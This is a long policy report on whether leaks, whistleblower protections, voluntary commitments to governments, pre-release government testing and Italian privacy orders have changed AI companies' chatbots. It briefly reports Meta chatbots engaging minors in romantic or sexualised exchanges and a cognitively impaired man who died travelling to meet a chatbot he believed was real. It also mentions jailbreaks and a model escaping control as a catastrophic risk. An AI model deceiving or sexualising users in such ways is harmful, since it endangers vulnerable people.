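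The leak is a weaker explanation for the January suspension than for the August changes. Five months had passed, and Fortune (2026) noted that Meta disclosed the suspension quietly, days before a trial in New Mexico over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. The state had filed that suit in December 2023, before the leak. The safety staff's messages became public three days after the suspension, but Meta had handed them over and knew they could come out. The trial probably determined the timing, though the leak had already made the characters hard to defend in front of a jury.

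The suspension was still in place in mid-2026. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, under-18s could talk to the company's general assistant, Meta AI, but not to characters. Parents who use Meta's supervision tools can see which topics a teenager has raised with the assistant in the past week, but not the messages themselves. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta extended this oversight to its separate AI app in October.

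One state has also made part of the restriction a legal duty. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) requires Meta to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults from simulating such exchanges with a minor, the use Sinha objected to in 2024. The order lasts five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. FOX Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* reports that the company vowed to appeal.

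Elsewhere, Meta is freer to change its policies. In August 2026 it settled with 52 attorneys general from states and territories for about $18 billion. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists protections covering screen time, notifications, feeds and contact with strangers, but none specific to chatbots. The attorneys general had threatened AI companies over chatbots a year earlier, yet their largest agreement with Meta left chatbots to the company's discretion in most of the country.

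The grade is *changed* for Meta's assistant and *stopped*, at least for now, for teenagers' use of its characters. Harm may have fallen less than these grades suggest. A Common Sense Media survey cited by Markey found that 72 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and many other companies offer them. Meta argued in its settlement announcement that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". It had a commercial reason to say so, because it wanted TikTok and YouTube to accept the same limits, but the point applies to chatbots too. The changes also did little for adults. On the day it published the rules, Reuters also reported that a man with a cognitive impairment had died while travelling to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was real (Hendrix, 2025, *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*).

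### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

A disclosure can also change who is free to speak. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to forfeit about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

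Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not use this power. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return. It dropped that promise from its standard exit papers.

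The disclosure almost certainly caused the change, since OpenAI had used the agreements for years and abandoned them within days. The concession was also easy to make, because OpenAI was giving up a threat it said it had never carried out and was competing for researchers who would have read the story. Anthropic followed in July, when a co-founder acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said the company would not enforce them against people with safety concerns.

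Former OpenAI employees could now call the company reckless, but they were still bound by confidentiality and could be sued for handing over the test results that showed it. On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, addressed this gap in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

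The last request was the hardest to accept, because it would have let an employee decide that the internal process had failed. OpenAI partly met the other requests and published its policy on raising concerns that October. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full.

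There is no sign that the exit agreements story or the letter changed an OpenAI product, so the grade is *no effect*. Neither identified a fault in a particular model that the company could fix. They may have made later disclosures easier. Some of the former employees who spoke to the New York Times in 2025 about the flattering ChatGPT update might have kept quiet if their savings had depended on their silence. But current staff spoke too, and they had received no release from an exit agreement.

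### What the law protects

The letter's signatories wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". California's general whistleblower law, for example, protects an employee who discloses information they reasonably believe reveals a breach of a statute or regulation. Federal law protects people who report securities fraud. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but can't name a law its release would break may have no protection.

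Evelyn Douek, an assistant professor at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that the legal questions raised by a company's own chatbot producing the kind of material Meta's rules covered were still unanswered. An employee who reported the rules would therefore have taken a risk without knowing how a court might rule.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly closes the gap. It protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground doesn't require anyone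 to have broken a law, but it covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through means such as a biological weapon or a model escaping control.

The act forbids companies to punish such reports or prevent them by contract. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for an immediate injunction and recover legal fees if they win. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

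These protections would probably not have helped whoever leaked Meta's rules. The harm, though serious, falls outside the act's definition of a catastrophic risk, and the act does not protect disclosures to journalists. Nor does it cover contractors, who used Meta's rules in their work. The act may better protect a tester who finds that a company has concealed a dangerous result about biological weapons. Official figures on its use are not due until 2027, when the attorney general must begin publishing an anonymised annual summary of employees' reports.

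The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would reach further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees. It would protect reports to regulators, Congress or a supervisor about any failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, but it would not protect leaks to the press either. People who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, where they could win their job back, twice their lost pay, and damages. No employment contract could waive these rights. The bill had not left committee by the end of 2025.

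### The costs of disclosure

Retaliation is hard to prove because companies can usually offer another reason for what they did. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, whom it accused of leaking a document. He said the document was a harmless draft he had shared with outside researchers for comments, and that he had earlier angered managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him over his security concerns. If California's new law had applied and covered his job and his memo, a court might have put the burden of proof on the company.

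Companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy. A document that proves a model is unsafe may also reveal how to build it or get around its safeguards, and publishing it would give that information to competitors and criminals as well as legislators. Federal trade secrets law already allows employees to disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Confidential reporting is a sensible compromise where a capable regulator exists, but it would have been a poor one for Meta's rules, because the officials who acted did so in response to the publicity.

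Leaks are also selective. Meta accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking" its documents, and the filing supports more than one reading. According to one message, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-age characters for romance. But according to a meeting summary from the same month, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed", and according to a later exchange, he rejected parental controls. The filing contained nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself. Someone who saw only one of these records would think him stricter or more lenient than he was. Leaks also expose some companies and not others. The attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, but only Meta's rulebook had leaked, and its competitors' rules may have been better or worse.

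The most lasting harm may be that companies write less down. In September 2025, current and former Meta researchers told Congress that the company's lawyers had begun screening research on sensitive subjects, such as children's safety, after Frances Haugen's 2021 leak. They said Meta had advised researchers to involve lawyers, so that legal privilege would cover the work, and to avoid words like "illegal". Meta called the allegations a false narrative stitched together from a few examples. If the researchers are right, the leak informed the public but left less for later investigators to find, and made it harder for Meta's own safety staff to put a warning on record.

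Willison (2025), a software developer, called the contents of Meta's rules "grim" but regretted that companies keep such documents confidential, because they are among the best descriptions of how a chatbot should behave. Publishing them routinely would reduce the need for leaks. Companies might then write blander documents and give the real instructions in meetings, but the staff and contractors who train a chatbot used by millions of people need detailed written guidance.

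## Do companies keep the promises they make to governments?

Leaks would matter less if AI companies routinely published what they knew about the risks of their products. In July 2023, seven of them made eight promises to the White House, including one to report on every major new model. Researchers have since checked how many the companies kept.

### What the companies signed

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

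The companies agreed to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to guard the weights of unreleased models, and to reward people who reported flaws. They also agreed to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, to publish reports on what their models can and can't do, to study risks to society such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer. They said they would keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

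In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries signed a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds it had set. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, which suggests that several of the 20 signatories were at least ten months late.

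Neither document set a penalty for breaking a promise or assigned anyone to check whether companies kept their promises. A consumer-protection case would be hard to bring, because the promise must have misled consumers about something that mattered to them, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker signed a document at the White House.

### Sixteen companies, 480 scores

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the White House commitments, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original text that a company either had or had not fulfilled. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the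 end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

OpenAI's result shows how the scoring works. It earned 25 of the 30 points, and Wang and colleagues list the five it missed:

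| Commitment | Points available | OpenAI's points | What OpenAI had not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking models to find weaknesses | 3 | 3 | |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 4 | |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 2 | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 2 | |
| Identifying AI-generated media | 4 | 4 | |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | Limitations; appropriate uses |
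| Research on risks to society | 4 | 3 | Empowered trust and safety teams |
| Helping with society's problems | 3 | 2 | Helping citizens understand AI |
| Total | 30 | 25 | |

Dividing 25 by 30 gives 83.3 per cent. All points count equally, so a company can earn almost a quarter of the total for public reporting alone by writing a thorough system card.

### What the scores measure

The scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, because they had published descriptions of pre-launch safety assessments. But the head of Google's review group removed her reviewers' recommendation against launching Bard. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, though in January of the same year its head of child safety policy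 had objected to romantic chatbot characters under 18. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave credit for a constructive step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere.

Eight of the companies didn't make models that produce sound or images, so they automatically got all four points for identifying AI-generated media. Apple did make such models, but it got none of those points and earned four points in total.

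The rubric can also be too harsh. A company may guard its weights well but not say how, since publishing the details could help a thief. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but no other evidence that they were keeping their word. The 17 per cent therefore doesn't show how easy the weights were to steal, although five companies did publish something about their security.

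It is even harder to tell whether the promises caused any of the good behaviour. The study scored only companies that had signed, so it has no comparison group. A company that was already doing the work would have scored well without promising anything. OpenAI, for instance, published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that followed in September averaged under 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would presumably have done so anyway to sell the models.

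The promise to share information with the government is the one most likely to have had a real effect. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for it, by signing agreements in 2024 that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. Companies had little commercial reason to do this on their own, and the agreements led to the pre-release reviews of 2026.

Vague wording also made the commitments easy to keep. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting flaws, but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said such programmes still arguably complied. He also said OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models,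 yet Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for bounties. OpenAI may have widened its programme by then, or Stein-Perlman and Wang's team may have interpreted the commitment differently.

The promise to test models before release had a similar weakness. According to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites, OpenAI rushed the internal testing of GPT-4o into one week in 2024. An insider said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI did test the model, as it had promised, but it had not promised to give testers as much time as they needed or to delay the release if they found a problem.

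No company is known to have stopped or delayed a launch because of the 2023 commitments. The grade for most of the commitments is *disclosed only*, and companies would probably have disclosed some of that information without them.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google had signed a promise to publish reports on models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time, so by its own account it owed the public a report on this one. The report was supposed to describe the safety tests, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of attempts to make it misbehave.

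Two weeks later, Google still hadn't published a report, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google told them that it had tested the model before releasing it and that the documents were "forthcoming". It didn't answer when they asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model. In Seoul, Google had promised to explain how governments and other outsiders took part in assessing its models. It had also given earlier versions of Gemini to the British institute.

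Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. The company had labelled the release experimental, as it had Bard. The White House commitment set no deadline, so Google could argue that it had kept its promise. But by the time the card appeared, millions of people could already use the model, and outside researchers had lost the chance to check Google's safety claims when checking would have been most useful. Press attention may have led Google to publish the card sooner, but the product stayed on sale throughout.

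Other companies had lapses similar to Google's. OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web sources, weeks after releasing it, and critics said Meta's report on Llama 4 was too short. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that safety standards were slipping across the industry as companies raced to be first. The Trump administration had also rescinded Biden's order on AI and was telling companies that growth came before safety. It left the commitments in place, but a company that broke one in 2025 had little reason to expect the White House to complain.

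Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, publishing the model card on the day it launched in November 2025. But by then European law required developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation, Google had signed the EU's code of practice, and it had already been embarrassed once. Any of these could explain the improvement at least as well as a 2023 promise that Google had treated loosely in the spring.

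### Why promises without penalties tend to fail

A company that keeps a demanding promise bears the whole burden itself but shares the benefit with every other signatory. If the public comes to trust AI companies more, even a company that did nothing gains. Outsiders can rarely tell which companies kept their promises, so a company that did gets little reward and may fall behind.

The chemical industry offers a better test of this argument than AI does. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American trade association for chemical makers set up the Responsible Care programme. Members had to adopt its principles and codes on pollution and safety, but the association had no outside inspectors and no real penalty for members that fell short.

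King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked by comparing members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the figures for toxic releases that US law requires factories to report, weighted them by how toxic each chemical was, and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and by some of the estimates they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

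The study doesn't prove that Responsible Care was useless. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the figures don't capture. Some non-members may also have copied the members' methods, which would hide part of the benefit. Still, the study is much stronger evidence than anyone has on AI promises, because it compares actual pollution at companies that did and didn't sign. Nobody could run the same study on the White House commitments, because almost every leading American developer signed them and no law requires AI companies to report yearly figures on the harm their products do.

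Defenders of voluntary commitments often accept that companies keep them unevenly, but argue that the commitments mainly help prepare for laws. Several people told Transformer that promises were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers try out an idea before making it binding. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, called the White House commitments "a foundation" for later work with governments around the world.

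Companies' promises can be useful as drafts of laws. In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and California now requires large developers to publish and follow them. A legislator proposing such a rule can point out that the companies have already agreed to it, which makes it harder for them to call it unworkable. But a promise's usefulness to legislators is no reason to expect a company to keep it when a competitor is about to launch. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth".

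### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

By 2026 the US government was testing models before release, though companies still took part voluntarily. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, often on models with safeguards reduced or removed.

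On 2 June President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

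The same month, the government showed that it could also compel companies. The Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models.

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when Altman told staff in a 25 June memo, reported by The Information, that the government had asked for a staggered release and would be "approving access customer by customer" at first. The next day OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the public and from people defending computer systems.

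CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone two days later. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

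The government's request *delayed* the launch, by 13 days if OpenAI would otherwise have launched on the date of the preview. The cause is unusually clear because OpenAI did not want the delay and publicly blamed the request for it. There is no public sign that the tests led OpenAI to change the model or its safeguards. If the tests found nothing serious, checking was worth the short delay. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed any problems if the tests did find them.

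It is less clear how voluntary the delay was. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic pulled its models, so OpenAI may have cooperated without any threat. But it accepted a restriction it disliked the same month the government drove a competitor's best products off the market. Altman told staff that agreeing was the quickest way to a wide release. Google faced no comparable danger when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its report. This difference probably explains much of why OpenAI complied with a request while Google neglected a written promise.

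### A framework nobody outside can read

Officials presented the finished framework to companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies that attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The administration did not publish the framework.

The known details of the framework come from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models (ones outsiders can use but not download) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials can review a model for up to 30 days, during which the company must keep it in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

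The limit on employees would be a real advance if companies followed it. Most earlier promises to governments concerned public releases, but Nolan notes that an unreleased model was partly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face. Excluding open models leaves a large gap, since some of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

People on both sides of the debate over AI regulation criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stricter federal rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, feared that the government was building a licensing system in secret. Officials have a fair reason to keep the cyber tests classified, since publishing them would show attackers which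 skills the government fears most. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model or the list of companies that get early access.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over the key documents. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise and publicly verifiable. The 2023 promises were vague, but the researchers could at least score companies against them because the text was public.

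No company is publicly known to have changed a launch because of the August framework. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra that month under its own safety framework, and a White House official told Axios only that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. Anthropic also made its own decision to delay its newest model by six weeks, which it announced on 30 November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic's filters against misuse were not yet good enough for such a capable model, and that the company had also limited employees' use of it. The government's reviewers may have influenced either decision in private, but neither company credited them.

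A company can also stop cooperating whenever it likes. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute had no legal power to require the companies to submit their models.

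Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants to replace part of this system with law. In the essay that announced the November delay, he suggested that Congress could let the federal testing centre decide when a company must pause training or hold back a model. Such a law would restrain Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic, and Amodei does not want them to overtake it while it waits.

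## Do orders from privacy regulators change chatbots?

Britain's AI Security Institute could not compel Anthropic to submit a model for testing when the company declined. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had much stronger powers. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy, although no European country yet had a law written for chatbots.

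### Why privacy law came first

The EU's AI Act was still a draft at the time, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied since May 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person. A chatbot company handles such information when it trains a model on web pages that name real people and when it stores what users type. For each use it needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that doesn't override the person's rights. It also has to explain what it does with the data.

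Article 58 of the regulation lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently, without going to court first. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing it, so a ban on processing users' data amounts to a ban on the service. A company that defies such an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

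When a company operates across Europe, the privacy regulator in the country of its main EU office normally takes the lead, an arrangement called the one-stop shop. OpenAI had no recognised EU office in early 2023, so each country's regulator could act within its own borders.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The president of Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, signed an emergency order on 30 March. The regulator objected that OpenAI didn't tell people how it used their data, had no adequate legal basis for training on it, and didn't check users' ages. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to explain itself.

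OpenAI blocked Italian users and wrote to the Garante on 3 April to offer a meeting. Its top managers met the regulators by video two days later. On 11 April the Garante set out its conditions in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, which contains nine demands. OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April to get the service back:

- publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data;
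- let people object to its use of data about them that it had obtained from others;
- let people correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was impossible;
- show users the privacy notice before they registered;
- stop citing a contract as its legal basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest;
- let users object to that training if it chose legitimate interest;
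- turn away users in Italy who gave an age under 18.

The other two demands had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. It also had to submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May and start carrying it out by 30 September.

ChatGPT returned with changes on 28 April, two days before the deadline, after being unavailable in one country for four weeks. The order was clearly the main cause of these changes, because they closely followed the Garante's list and OpenAI made them within 17 days of receiving it.

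### Which changes went beyond Italy?

The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023) describes a box asking users with Italian addresses to confirm their age. Returning users in Italy also saw a "welcome back" page with links to the new privacy policy. These local features are the best evidence that the regulator's order changed ChatGPT, since a general plan to improve privacy would not explain why OpenAI treated users in Italy differently. But the age check relied on the age a user declared, so a child could get past it by lying.

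OpenAI extended the right to object to more people than the Garante required. The Garante had required some of the tools for objecting "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that all European users got a form to keep their chats out of training. OpenAI may have found one European system cheaper to run, or hoped to satisfy other authorities that were starting to ask questions.

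The Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, noted that some of the new information also reached people outside Europe (ANSA, *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT*, 2023). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that the regulator had in effect imposed the first rules on generative AI (*Italy's Data Protection Agency Lifts Ban on ChatGPT*, 2023).

OpenAI did less about the demands that fell due after its return. The Garante later found that it had not carried out the information campaign. No court has examined that finding, but it is consistent with OpenAI's incentives. The company had to meet the first seven demands before it could reopen in Italy, but by 15 May the service had already been running again for more than two weeks.

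### The fine that disappeared

The Garante finished its investigation in November 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 data breach to the regulator, had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had told people too little and had no system to verify users' ages. It also ordered a new six-month media campaign. According to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned.

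OpenAI didn't have to pay while it appealed, as long as it guaranteed the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's sole European establishment on 15 February 2024, nine months before the fine. The judge held that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish authority then.

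The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then. The judge replied that a court would then have to decide what kind of breach had occurred before knowing which authority was entitled to investigate. Under European guidelines, a pending case should also move to the new lead authority, and other national regulators had sent their files on OpenAI to Dublin.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. Ireland's authority over the company comes from the Irish subsidiary, which had no part in conduct that ended before the subsidiary was recognised. They fear that other foreign companies could launch first, then open an EU office when fines are approaching to end every pending case. The gap is serious, but there is little evidence that OpenAI planned to exploit it. OpenAI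 had incorporated the Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order.

When the court's reasoning was published in May 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). PPC Land also cites an estimate that nearly 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018 has been annulled or is under challenge.

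The ruling leaves the power to suspend a service largely intact. The judge noted that Article 66 of the GDPR still lets any national authority take urgent provisional measures, even when another country's authority is in charge. Such measures can last at most three months, but OpenAI gave in after four weeks.

### Replika and Character.AI

The Garante had used the same emergency power two months before the ChatGPT order. On 2 February 2023 it told Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data because of the risks to children. Luka said it excluded minors, but it had no system for checking ages.

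The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. Its press release, *AI* (2025), also announced a new inquiry into how Luka had trained the model. Luka had added age checks by then, but the Garante tested them and still found them deficient in several respects. The grade is *changed*, but more than two years after the order the Garante still did not think the app reliably kept children out. Children's access had been its main reason for acting. Luka is challenging the fine in court.

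Character.AI received a lighter penalty. The Garante opened an inquiry in November 2024 and fined the company €158,000 on 3 July 2026. OECD's *Italian Privacy Authority Fines Character.AI for Data Protection and Child Safety Failures* (2026) lists the failures as inadequate safeguards for minors, weak age verification and late compliance with European rules. The Garante also ordered corrective measures. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026) lists the GDPR articles the company breached. Complying with them means writing clearer notices, protecting users' data by default, appointing a representative in the EU and assessing the service's risks in advance.

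The fine was about $180,500, roughly 1 per cent of the one the Garante had tried to impose on OpenAI. It probably would not cover an experienced California engineer's salary for a year, and a working age-verification system costs far more to build and run. A company that thought only about money would do better to pay such a fine every couple of years than to comply. The corrective order therefore matters more than the fine, because ignoring it could lead to a much larger penalty. The Garante did not bring about Character.AI's biggest change for minors, since the company had already ended open-ended chat for under-18s the previous autumn.

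### What the ban cost Italians

Monash University economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used Italy's ChatGPT ban as a natural experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries over the same days. In the first two business days of the ban, programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50 per cent less likely to publish a release, meaning a finished version of their software.

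That figure represents a drop of about 1.2 percentage points, because programmers in this group published a release on only about 2.4 per cent of days. Their other activity did not clearly fall, nor did any activity by programmers who listed no organisation. The effect was gone by the third business day.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger study that reached almost the opposite conclusion. It covered more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on how much Italians produced, though they resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Less experienced users became about 10 per cent more likely to do productive work on a given day during the ban's first two business days, and project owners accepted a larger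 share of their changes.

ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that took them a long time to fix, or it may have distracted them. The gain in beginners' output could be due to chance, because two of the three measures were significant only at the 10 per cent level. There is stronger evidence that their work was better. Neither version supports the claim that the ban did lasting damage to Italian programmers, although both cover only its first days.

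Many Italians also looked for ways round the ban. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index of Google searches, according to the 2023 paper. They averaged about 21 points above the expected level that week. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 per cent. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban's effect on developers, warns that evasion makes such effects look smaller than they were, because some people counted as cut off were still using ChatGPT. The order also didn't cover GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, so programmers could keep using it.

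### The case against the orders

Italian lawyers criticised the ChatGPT order within days. In a message quoted by Benedetto (2023), Carlo Blengino complained that the Garante's president had signed it alone, on grounds of extreme urgency that the order never explained. ChatGPT had been public for four months by then, so the Garante could probably have waited a few days for its other members to meet. They ratified the order on 8 April.

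The later fine also looked excessive to some people who thought OpenAI was at fault. Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, points out in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) that the fine was close to the €20 million Italy had imposed on Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance. He still thinks the findings against OpenAI are hard to dispute.

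Enforcement was also fragmented. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened investigations of ChatGPT in 2023, and a European task force tried to coordinate them. People in these countries had the same rights as Italians under the same regulation, but only Italy suspended the service. By March 2026, no other authority had issued a final decision about the launch.

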